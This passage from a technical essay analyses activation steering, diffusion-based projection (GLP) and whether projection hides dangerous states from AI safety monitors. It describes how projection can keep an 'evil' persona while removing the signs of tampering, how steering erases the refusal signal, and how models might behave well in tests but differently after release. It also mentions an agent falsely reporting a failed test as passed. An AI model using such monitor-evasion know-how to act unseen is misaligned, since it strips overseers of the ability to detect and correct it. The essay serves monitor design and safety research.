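where σ = t/(1 − t), which is 1 at t = 0.5. About 95% of a push would survive in a direction with variance 10, 71% in one with variance 1, and 10% in one with variance 0.01. Rescaling gives each single coordinate a variance of 1, but coordinates vary together, so some directions still vary far more than others.

These shares are higher than the 50% and 1% that a single denoising step kept in the first section's example, which used the same noise and variances of 1 and 0.01. A single step returns an average, so its outputs cluster closer to the mean, whereas the full sequence restores the natural spread of the data. A steering vector built from two kinds of ordinary text probably lies largely along directions in which ordinary activations vary, so much of it should remain.

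The projection takes roughly eight times as much computation as running Llama 8B itself. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and the projection runs it 19 times per token.

### How closely the GLP matches real activations

The table gives results for Llama 8B. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations, and lower is better. "Added loss" is how much worse Llama predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. The probes cover the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test SAEs.

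| Measure | SAE | GLP | Real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance from real activations | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.60 |
| Added loss, base model | 0.1976 | 0.0513 | 0 |
| Added loss, chat model | 0.2224 | 0.0860 | 0 |
| Probe on the single best unit, AUC | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Probe on all units, AUC | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For the Fréchet distance, the GLP generated activations from pure noise, while the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing real ones. The 2.60 is the distance between two samples of real activations, so the GLP is well short of a perfect match. It came much closer on Llama 1B, at 0.53 against a minimum of 0.22. Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones, partly because they look alike in a plot of the two directions of greatest variation. But SAE reconstructions look just as realistic in that plot. Neither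 the Fréchet distance nor the plot would show whether the GLP has learned rare activations, such as those under a jailbreak.

The result for added loss is more impressive. If the loss is measured with the natural logarithm, the probability of the correct next token falls by about 5% on average with the GLP and 18% with the SAE. The GLP therefore preserves more of the information the model uses to predict ordinary web text.

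Luo and colleagues added a little noise to each original activation, passed it through the GLP once and trained the probes on the GLP's internal units. A single unit often corresponded to a concept such as baseball, which helps with interpreting the model. But a probe on all the units was only as accurate as one on the original activations, so the GLP did not make monitoring more accurate. Because none of these probes was used on projected activations, the results don't show what information projection preserves. A test like the one Smith and colleagues ran on SAEs, with a harmful-intent probe on reconstructed activations from unfamiliar prompts, would be more informative.

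The GLP improves predictably with more computation. For Llama 1B, the training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The gap above 0.52 halves each time C grows 60-fold. The 0.52 remains because no network can predict the noise perfectly. Steering and single-unit probes improved along with the loss, and the longest training run took only 5.6 days on one graphics processor, so much better GLPs are affordable. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) has already applied the design to ESM-2, a language model of protein sequences.

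### More of the trait at the same fluency

Luo and colleagues tested the projection by steering models at many strengths, with and without it, and having a language model score each output for fluency and for the intended trait. At equal fluency, outputs produced with the projection showed more of the trait. This was true for 500 randomly chosen SAE features, for positive and negative sentiment, and for three personas in the chat version of Llama 8B (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up).

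The projection improved the trade-off between the trait and fluency, so it must have removed more of what damaged the text than of what produced the trait. Simply undoing part of the push would have had the same effect as using a smaller α, which gives less of the trait and better fluency.

For the evil persona, steering at α = 3.0 with the projection gave the same fluency score, 34 out of 100, as steering at α = 2.0 without it. Without the projection, the answer to a question about privacy was a clumsy boast about the model's supreme knowledge. With it, the answer was a more sustained speech expressing delight in users' helplessness. The low score means the text was still visibly disordered, but a better GLP might allow the same trait with fewer signs of tampering.

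The projection can thus remove the awkwardness that would alert a reader while keeping the intervention's effect. The GLP isn't trained to distinguish a cruel persona from a kind one. Web pages presumably contain plenty of cruel speech and fictional villains, so the activations behind such text may be quite ordinary. Luo and colleagues consider the safety risk minimal because the GLP can only generate activations, not text or images. This limits the risk from people without access to a model's activations, but anyone who can steer an open model can also add a GLP to it.

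A probe for the trait itself might still work after the projection. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested a similar probe on a vision-language model, using frames optimised to push the model's activations in a chosen direction. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, a probe on that direction caught between 91% and 100% of cases. It fired on at most 7% of prompts when the frame contained random noise of the same size. The probe was detecting the direction of the push rather than any disturbance, so a projection that preserves the direction should leave the probe's signal largely intact.

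Such a probe works only for directions that someone has chosen to monitor, and steering can erase the signal it detects. In the same experiments, the model's refusal direction normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.55 with a frame that encouraged compliance. A projection probably wouldn't restore the difference, because in that direction a harmful request now looks like an ordinary harmless one.

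### Diffusion loss as an alarm

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss under the GLP might flag unusual activations. They did not test this, and no later test seems to have been published. A similar score exists for computer chips. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026) adds noise to a description of each chip at several medium noise levels and averages the errors in the network's predictions of that noise. The equivalent for the GLP would be the average, over several values of t, of

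‖û − (ε − z₀)‖².

This is the reconstruction error in another form. Since z_t = z₀ + t(ε − z₀), a predicted velocity û implies a clean activation ẑ₀ = z_t − tû. Substituting one into the other gives

‖û − (ε − z₀)‖ = ‖ẑ₀ − z₀‖/t.

The loss rises as the GLP's reconstruction of an activation gets worse, so a tampered activation that the GLP reconstructs well still has a low loss.

*SurvAD* (2026) gives a formula for this problem in images. If a share S of an anomaly of size |d| survives reconstruction, the error, meaning the difference between input and output, contains only |d|(1 − S) of it. In the Gaussian example, 71% of a push in a direction with variance 1 survived, leaving 29% in the error. The more of a steering vector the GLP preserves, the less of it appears in the error.

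A strong push could still be detected, since 29% of a vector as long as the activation is a large error. But the monitor would have to score the activation before the projection, because the projection replaces it with one that is fairly typical under the GLP, and the score would probably be much lower. A system that already runs the projection could also record the distance between the original and projected activations with little extra computation. *PsyDrift* (2026) uses that distance as an anomaly score for vectors that summarise data about people with and without autism, after training its diffusion model only on the people without it.

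The GLP also scores each token separately. According to *TrajGuard* (2026), jailbreaks show up as a sustained drift of activations in one direction, not as sudden anomalies at single tokens. Each activation in such a drift might get an ordinary score from a GLP. Adding up evidence over many tokens, as DART does, could help if the individual scores were at least slightly raised.

Some unwanted behaviour may hardly change the activations. In *mad research update 2*, EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on models that behave differently in two contexts. The detectors' performance depended largely on how far apart the average activations for the two contexts were. They could not reliably detect the odd behaviour in one Llama model that clearly had it, and EleutherAI called the results "discouraging".

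### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. They use "manifold" to mean the exact set of activations that a model can compute from text, the first of the three meanings in the opening section.

The proof compares a steered activation on one prompt with an unsteered activation on another, and treats the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights. For common designs this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. The proof rules out the first case by finding weights that make the distance nonzero. A model with random initial weights therefore has probability zero of producing a match, and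 earlier work showed that ordinary training does not change this. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability of a match between any of them is also zero.

Mishra and colleagues prove this for random steering vectors and for differences of averages. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. But in experiments on a model with heavily rounded weights, the steered activations still didn't match those of any prompt the researchers tried.

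The theorem does not imply that steered activations are far from ordinary ones. Similarly, there are only countably many fractions, so a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes. Prompts of limited length produce only finitely many activations, so there are gaps between them, but the theorem gives no minimum distance. It applies even to a steering vector a billion times shorter than the activation, which no learned model would detect. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

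The GLP learns a density that also covers the gaps between the activations of real prompts. Its outputs depend on continuous random noise, so they almost surely match no prompt's activations. Projecting a steered activation onto the learned manifold therefore makes it more typical without returning it to a state that some text could have produced.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts for steered activations in three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used an algorithm that tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead accepted the token with the nearest activation at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the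 model's unsteered answer.

Choosing the nearest token is also a projection, but onto the activations of real prompts. It removed the steering, while the GLP's projection kept much of it. Both methods return something "on the manifold", so a developer cannot tell from that description alone whether an intervention has been undone.

The exact set allows a simple check for steering, in which a monitor with the prompt and an untouched copy of the model recomputes the activations and compares them with the observed ones. Any steering would show up as a difference, even if a GLP had made the steered activations look natural. The check doubles the computation, and it cannot detect jailbreaks because their activations come from real prompts.

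The theorem also matters to anyone who uses steering to create test cases for a monitor. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful answers in front of a request, which made the model more likely to comply. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved further from those that steering produced. Two interventions with the same effect on behaviour can therefore produce different activations, and a monitor that detects one might miss the other.

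### Steering along a curve

The GLP corrects an activation after the push. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead choose a path that stays close to ordinary activations from the start. One example uses questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts across the loop, where there are hardly any ordinary activations.

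Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to the 64 directions in which they varied most and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. As they moved along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. Along a straight line between the same two days, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and words that were not days sometimes became more likely than any single day. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the model's answers strayed from its normal ones about 2.8 times as far on average along the straight line as along the curve.

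The comparison gives manifold steering a slight advantage. Manifold steering changed only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages. Some of the improvement may have come from keeping information about the prompt. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 directions would have been a better comparison.

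Manifold steering changes only 64 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, which is an advantage for a monitor, because a probe that reads only the other 4,032 receives exactly what it would have received without the intervention. The GLP, by contrast, regenerates the whole vector. But manifold steering could not defend against an attack outside the 64 directions, since whatever it leaves unchanged continues to affect the model. It also requires labelled examples of the concept, such as the seven days, and could not correct an unknown anomaly.

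Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the model's answers change naturally from one value to another, without requiring the activations to look ordinary. The resulting paths were much closer to the curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, the paths scored 0.77 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The search covered only 32 directions and simple tasks, but it suggests that steering a model while keeping its output natural may also make its activations look more natural, even when no one is trying to evade a monitor.

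### Models that notice noise in their activations

Language models can sometimes detect random disturbances in their own activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave each of eight models two sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them, either by adding Gaussian noise or by dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy at suitable disturbance strengths, and most reached 100%.

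In another test, the models read a single sentence and answered whether anything had been done to it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time for noise and 66.0% for dropout. They still rarely answered "yes" when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbances did not simply make them agree with everything. At slightly lower strengths, they still answered easy questions about the sentences with at least 95% accuracy.

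These disturbances differ from a GLP projection, which acts at one layer and removes most of the noise it adds. The projection still leaves random changes in the details of an activation, and the added loss shows that these changes affect later layers. A model might therefore be able to recognise when its activations are being projected, though nobody appears to have tested this. An easy test would be to project the activations of one sentence and ask the same questions.

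If models can recognise the projection, later layers must contain some trace of it, which a probe there might also detect. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could distinguish dropout from noise. They also warn that a model that recognises dropout could distinguish training from normal use and behave differently in each. Similarly, if a developer used the projection during tests but switched it off after release to save computation, a model that recognised it could behave well in the tests and differently after release.

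## Would projection hide an anomaly from a safety monitor?

Projection makes activations more typical, so it could hide a dangerous state from a monitor that relies on something unusual. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The projecting model learns from ordinary activations.
2. Some dangerous states differ from ordinary ones in directions where ordinary activations vary little.
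3. Projection shrinks differences in those directions.
4. The monitor reads only the projected activations.
5. The monitor can therefore miss those dangerous states.

Each premise has exceptions, and they affect which monitor a developer should choose.

### Bad behaviour in the training data

Developers often train projecting models on web text, which contains a lot of bad behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined an SAE trained on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed its own pretraining data. The feature that was most effective for steering the model towards misaligned answers responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

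Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Steering with a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

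A projecting model trained on text that includes villainous personas would probably leave such a persona in place, and the language model would still act on it. A probe could detect the persona, but an alarm based on reconstruction error would probably not go off. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies that were present in their training data.

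A developer could train the projecting model only on harmless text, but then it might also treat unfamiliar harmless text as anomalous. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found this problem in anomaly detectors trained on about 206,000 safe examples per model. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, one detector separated safe responses from harmful ones with an AUC between 0.856 and 0.937. When the test also included two kinds of harmless text absent from training, the AUC fell to between 0.386 and 0.750. On two of the five models it was below 0.5, which means the detector more often than not rated a harmful response as less anomalous than a harmless one.

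Chen and colleagues fixed this using labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The two kinds fell into different clusters of activations, so adjusting the score for each cluster raised the AUC to at least 0.962. This correction might work less well after projection, because projection could move both kinds into the same ordinary clusters.

### Where dangerous states differ from ordinary ones

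A direction is narrow if ordinary activations vary little along it, and wide if they vary a lot. The best evidence that anomalies show up in narrow directions comes from an image classifier. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, sorted the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 classifier's last hidden layer from widest to narrowest. Classifying images with only the nine widest gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while the other 503 gave 20.5%.

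The narrow directions were more useful for detecting photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never been trained on. Kamoi and Kobayashi used the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the deviation in each direction by the ordinary standard deviation there, then squares and adds the results. The AUC was 0.941 with the 503 narrow directions and 0.881 with the nine wide ones. A projection that erased the narrow directions would therefore remove the better evidence of an anomaly without reducing the classifier's accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the loss.

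House numbers aren't harmful content, though, and a language model may represent danger differently. Chen and colleagues' results on language models are mixed. One of their detectors adapts an SAE to each cluster of safe activations and uses the length of the reconstruction error as its score. Its average AUC on the five larger models was 0.909, so the reconstruction error does contain evidence of harmful responses. But a detector that used only the SAE features most often active on safe text did almost as well, at 0.904. On GPT-oss-20B, ignoring the rarer features raised this second detector's AUC from 0.781 to 0.900. Much of the evidence was therefore in features that are often active on ordinary text, and a projection is more likely to preserve those.

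Both detectors performed much worse than a supervised probe. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reconstruction-error detector caught between 45% and 72% of harmful responses, depending on the model, while the probe caught between 91% and 96%.

Some dangerous states may not look unusual in any direction. In *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, Bauer (2026) defines an anomaly as anything that a projection onto normal data would change. His network detected faulty products almost perfectly on one benchmark (AUC 0.999), but he accepts that it cannot fully handle "logical anomalies", which can look entirely normal locally, like a shoebox that holds two left shoes. A language model agent that reports a failed test as passed might be a similar case, if its activations resemble those behind a truthful report. Such a state would have nothing unusual for projection to remove, so projection would not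 hide it, but an anomaly detector would miss it even without projection.

### A Gaussian example

We can calculate how much a projection can hide along one direction if we assume that ordinary activations there are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, after the rescaling in Luo and colleagues' method. Mixing an activation x with standard Gaussian noise ε at t = 0.5 gives (x + ε)/2.

Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, solved deterministic denoising exactly for Gaussian data. As the standard deviation of the noise falls from σ₁ to σ₀, the process multiplies the vector's component in this direction by

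√((s² + σ₀²)/(s² + σ₁²)).

Here σ₁ = 1 and σ₀ = 0, so the projected activation is

x̂ = k(x + ε), with k = s/√(s² + 1).

If something adds a deviation δ to x, the share k of it survives, as in the previous section's simplified case. How easily a monitor can detect the deviation depends on its size relative to the ordinary spread:

- Before projection, the ordinary standard deviation is s, so the deviation is δ/s standard deviations.
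- After projection, ordinary activations have variance k²(s² + 1) = s², the same as before. The deviation is now kδ, which is δ/√(s² + 1) standard deviations.
- The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (1 − k)x − kε. The deviation shifts it by (1 − k)δ, and its ordinary variance is (1 − k)²s² + k², which simplifies to 2s²(1 − k). The shift is therefore (δ/s)√((1 − k)/2) standard deviations.

The table gives the results for a narrow and a wide direction.

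| | Narrow: s = 0.1, δ = 2 | Wide: s = 3, δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the deviation that survives (k) | 10% | 95% |
| Standard deviations before projection | 20 | 2 |
| Standard deviations after projection | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviations in the reconstruction error | 13 | 0.3 |

Suppose the alarm goes off at three standard deviations above the mean, a threshold that about one ordinary activation in 740 exceeds. A monitor that reads the original activation or the error would catch practically every deviation of this size in the narrow direction, while one that reads the projected activation would catch about 16%.

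In the wide direction, the projected activation is almost as informative as the original, while the error contains very little information. The two readings therefore reveal different anomalies. They are equally sensitive at s ≈ 0.58, where k is one half. The error is more sensitive in narrower directions, and the projected activation in wider ones.

Real activations are not Gaussian. Wang and Vastola found that the Gaussian formula closely matched trained image models at moderate and high noise, and they used it to skip the first 15–30% of the denoising steps while keeping image quality high. At low noise, a mixture of several Gaussians fitted better. If activations also form clusters, a projection might move an anomaly into the nearest cluster, where a monitor would treat it as typical. Wang and Vastola did not test activations, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide.

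Other kinds of projection may not shrink an anomaly at all. Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder reconstructs some points perfectly, however far they are from the training data. In their simplest nonlinear example, all the ordinary points lie on a diagonal line, and the autoencoder also reconstructs points much further along that line. The reconstruction error for those points is zero, so an alarm based on it would miss them. A monitor applied to the output could still catch them because they are so far from the ordinary points.

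### What a monitor cannot recover

The projection loses information when it adds noise. The denoising only rescales what is left, so shrinking a deviation does not by itself hide it. In the example, a monitor could divide x̂ by k to get x + ε, however small k is, but it could not remove ε without knowing the random numbers the projection used. An SAE adds no noise, but it loses information when it leaves out a direction completely.

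The data-processing inequality covers all these cases. Let Y be the fact that a monitor should report, such as whether the state is dangerous. The mutual information I(Y; x) measures how much x reduces uncertainty about Y. If x̂ is computed from x alone, perhaps with random noise that is unrelated to Y, then

I(Y; x̂) ≤ I(Y; x).

A monitor that reads the projected activation x̂ cannot recover information that the projection removed from the original activation x. The best monitor of x is at least as good as the best monitor of x̂, because anyone with x could compute x̂ and apply the same monitor to it. We cannot tell from this inequality how much information a projection loses, and for some properties it may lose none.

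The argument from the data processing inequality also assumes that the monitor can use all the information in its input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) object in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that this is unrealistic. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but most readers can use only the plain text. They define usable information by how well a limited set of predictors can predict the target, and processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A linear probe is a very limited predictor, so a projection could help it.

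Altering an image classifier's activations has improved a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) used a score based on the classifier's output to detect images unlike those in ImageNet. With the threshold set so that 95% of ImageNet images passed, 58.41% of the unfamiliar images passed too. *ReAct* then capped every activation in the last hidden layer at the 90th percentile of ordinary activations, which reduced that share to 31.43%. Unfamiliar images tended to produce a few very large activations that made the classifier overconfident, and the cap removed these.

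This result is a counterexample to the idea that making activations more typical always hides anomalies, but it depended on a moderate cap. When the cap was so low that only 65% of ordinary activations fell below it, 74.62% of the unfamiliar images passed, more than with no cap.

Sun and colleagues note that the classifier can still use the original activations once an image has passed the check, so the improvement does not require changing the classifier's computation. A projection that helps a monitor can likewise be part of the monitor. But access to the original activations is not enough by itself to detect anomalies reliably. In the same test, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the classifier's internal activations, missed 87.43% of the unfamiliar images.

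### Reading before the projection

The easiest premise for a developer to change is that the monitor reads only projected activations. If the monitor reads x just before the projection, it has access to everything the model has computed at that layer. In the Gaussian example, reading x there gives the clearest reading in both directions.

The best layer for a monitor may come after the projection. Chen and colleagues took activations from the middle and later layers, where safety-relevant features have emerged. Sun and colleagues found that unfamiliar images were less distinctive in early layers. Moving the projection later would help the monitor, but Lamb and colleagues warned that an attack may have done its damage by then.

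A monitor of x may also raise an alarm about something that the projection then removes. The alarm is false if the developer wants to predict the model's output, but not if they want to find out what happened inside the model.

### Logging the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is most useful if the system keeps the whole vector rather than just its length. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent directions, each with standard deviation 1 except the narrow one. On ordinary activations, the squared length of the error is then about 2,400, with a standard deviation of 53. The deviation in the narrow direction adds only about 3, or 0.06 standard deviations, but it is 13 standard deviations for a monitor that checks that direction.

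A general anomaly detector has no specific direction to check, but it can divide the error in each direction by its ordinary standard deviation and combine the results, as the Mahalanobis distance does. The anomaly raises this total by about 2.0 standard deviations. The same calculation gives a rise of 4.4 with the original activations and 0.04 with the projected ones. So a detector of unknown anomalies would lose almost all of the signal by using only the projected activations, and about half by using only the error.

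An error vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up about 8 kilobytes per token. A developer could avoid most of this storage by keeping the text and the projection's random seed instead, then recomputing the vectors when needed.

Bauer's work suggests another improvement. His ideal projection changes as few values as possible:

Π(x) = argmin ‖x − y‖₀ over all normal images y,

where ‖x − y‖₀ counts the values that differ. On a photograph of a scratched product, it would repair the scratch and copy every other pixel exactly, so the error would be zero everywhere else. Bauer approximates this by pasting foreign textures onto normal images and training a network to remove them. The approach works because neighbouring pixels help to predict one another. The numbers in an activation have no such neighbours, so it may not work as well there.

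### Projecting only a copy

If the projection is only for detection, the model can keep using its original activations while the monitor projects a copy. The projection cannot damage the model's answers, and the monitor has the original activation x, its projection x̂ and the error between them. Chatterjee and colleagues use this arrangement to find abnormal cells, and the specialist still has the original image. Their results are modest, so keeping all the information does not guarantee a good detector.

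The drawback is that the model gets no protection. A developer who also wants protection could let the model use x̂ and run x through the remaining layers only for the monitor. A monitor at a late layer could then read activations that never went through the projection. This requires a second pass through those layers for every token. The second pass would also have to process the text that the protected model wrote, so it would not show what the unprotected model would have done next.

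### Training on safety-relevant data

In the Gaussian example, adding dangerous examples to the projecting model's training data to preserve the evidence makes detection harder. Suppose the extra data lead the model to treat the narrow direction as having a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. The share k then rises from 10% to 71%, so more of the dangerous deviation reaches the later layers, but so does the same share of the added noise. The reading after projection stays at 2.0 standard deviations because it still depends only on x + ε, while the reading in the error falls from 13 to 0.8.

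Adding less noise would preserve more of the evidence. When the projection starts at t = 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the original training data, the reading after projection is 13 standard deviations. However, 67% of the deviation then reaches the later layers, so the projection provides less protection.

Smith and colleagues found that better training data can help a little with an SAE, because the data affect which directions the SAE leaves out. A developer should therefore find out how a particular projection loses information before trying to fix the loss with data.

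### Losing the record or losing the alarm

The harm from a missed anomaly depends on whether the projection also removes the danger. If it does, the model behaves safely, but a monitor that reads only the projected activations has no record of the attack. The attacker can then keep trying unnoticed, whereas a record of the early failures would let the operator close the account.

The record also matters when nobody is attacking. A model may enter a dangerous state because of a flaw in its training. If the projection corrects that state every time, developers may never find the flaw. It would remain in the model and could cause harm if they later remove or replace the projection.

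Losing the alarm is more serious if the projection leaves the danger in place. The Gaussian example shows how this could happen. Suppose a dangerous state deviates by 6 in the wide direction, which changes the model's behaviour, and has a side effect of 2 in the narrow direction, which does not. Before projection, the side effect is 20 standard deviations from normal, which makes the state easy to detect. After projection, 95% of the wide deviation remains, but the side effect is only 2 standard deviations from normal.

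Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier had this structure. Its decisions depended on the wide directions, but the narrow ones were better for detecting unfamiliar images. Projection with the Generative Latent Prior may also remove evidence that a language model was steered, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

An operator whose only monitor reads the projected activations can't tell whether the projection removed the danger, whether it removed only the evidence, or whether there was no danger at all, because the alarm is silent in all three cases. Comparing the original activations with the model's behaviour would at least show which anomalies the projection had made harmless.

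### Attackers who know about the monitor

The deviations discussed so far were not chosen to avoid detection. Bouman and Heskes warn that an attacker could exploit the regions that an autoencoder reconstructs well. Combining a reconstruction-error alarm with a monitor that reads the repaired input gives less protection than it appears to, because both depend on the same learned model and can fail together, as MagNet's two parts did. Anyone who can optimise against an activation monitor can attack it in similar ways.

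The image cases still give a reason to keep the originals. An attacker who got an image past MagNet in 2017 had to fool only the detectors that existed then. If the operator had stored the original image, researchers could test it again with every detector invented since. Even these newer detectors couldn't find any evidence in MagNet's reconstruction that the autoencoder had removed.
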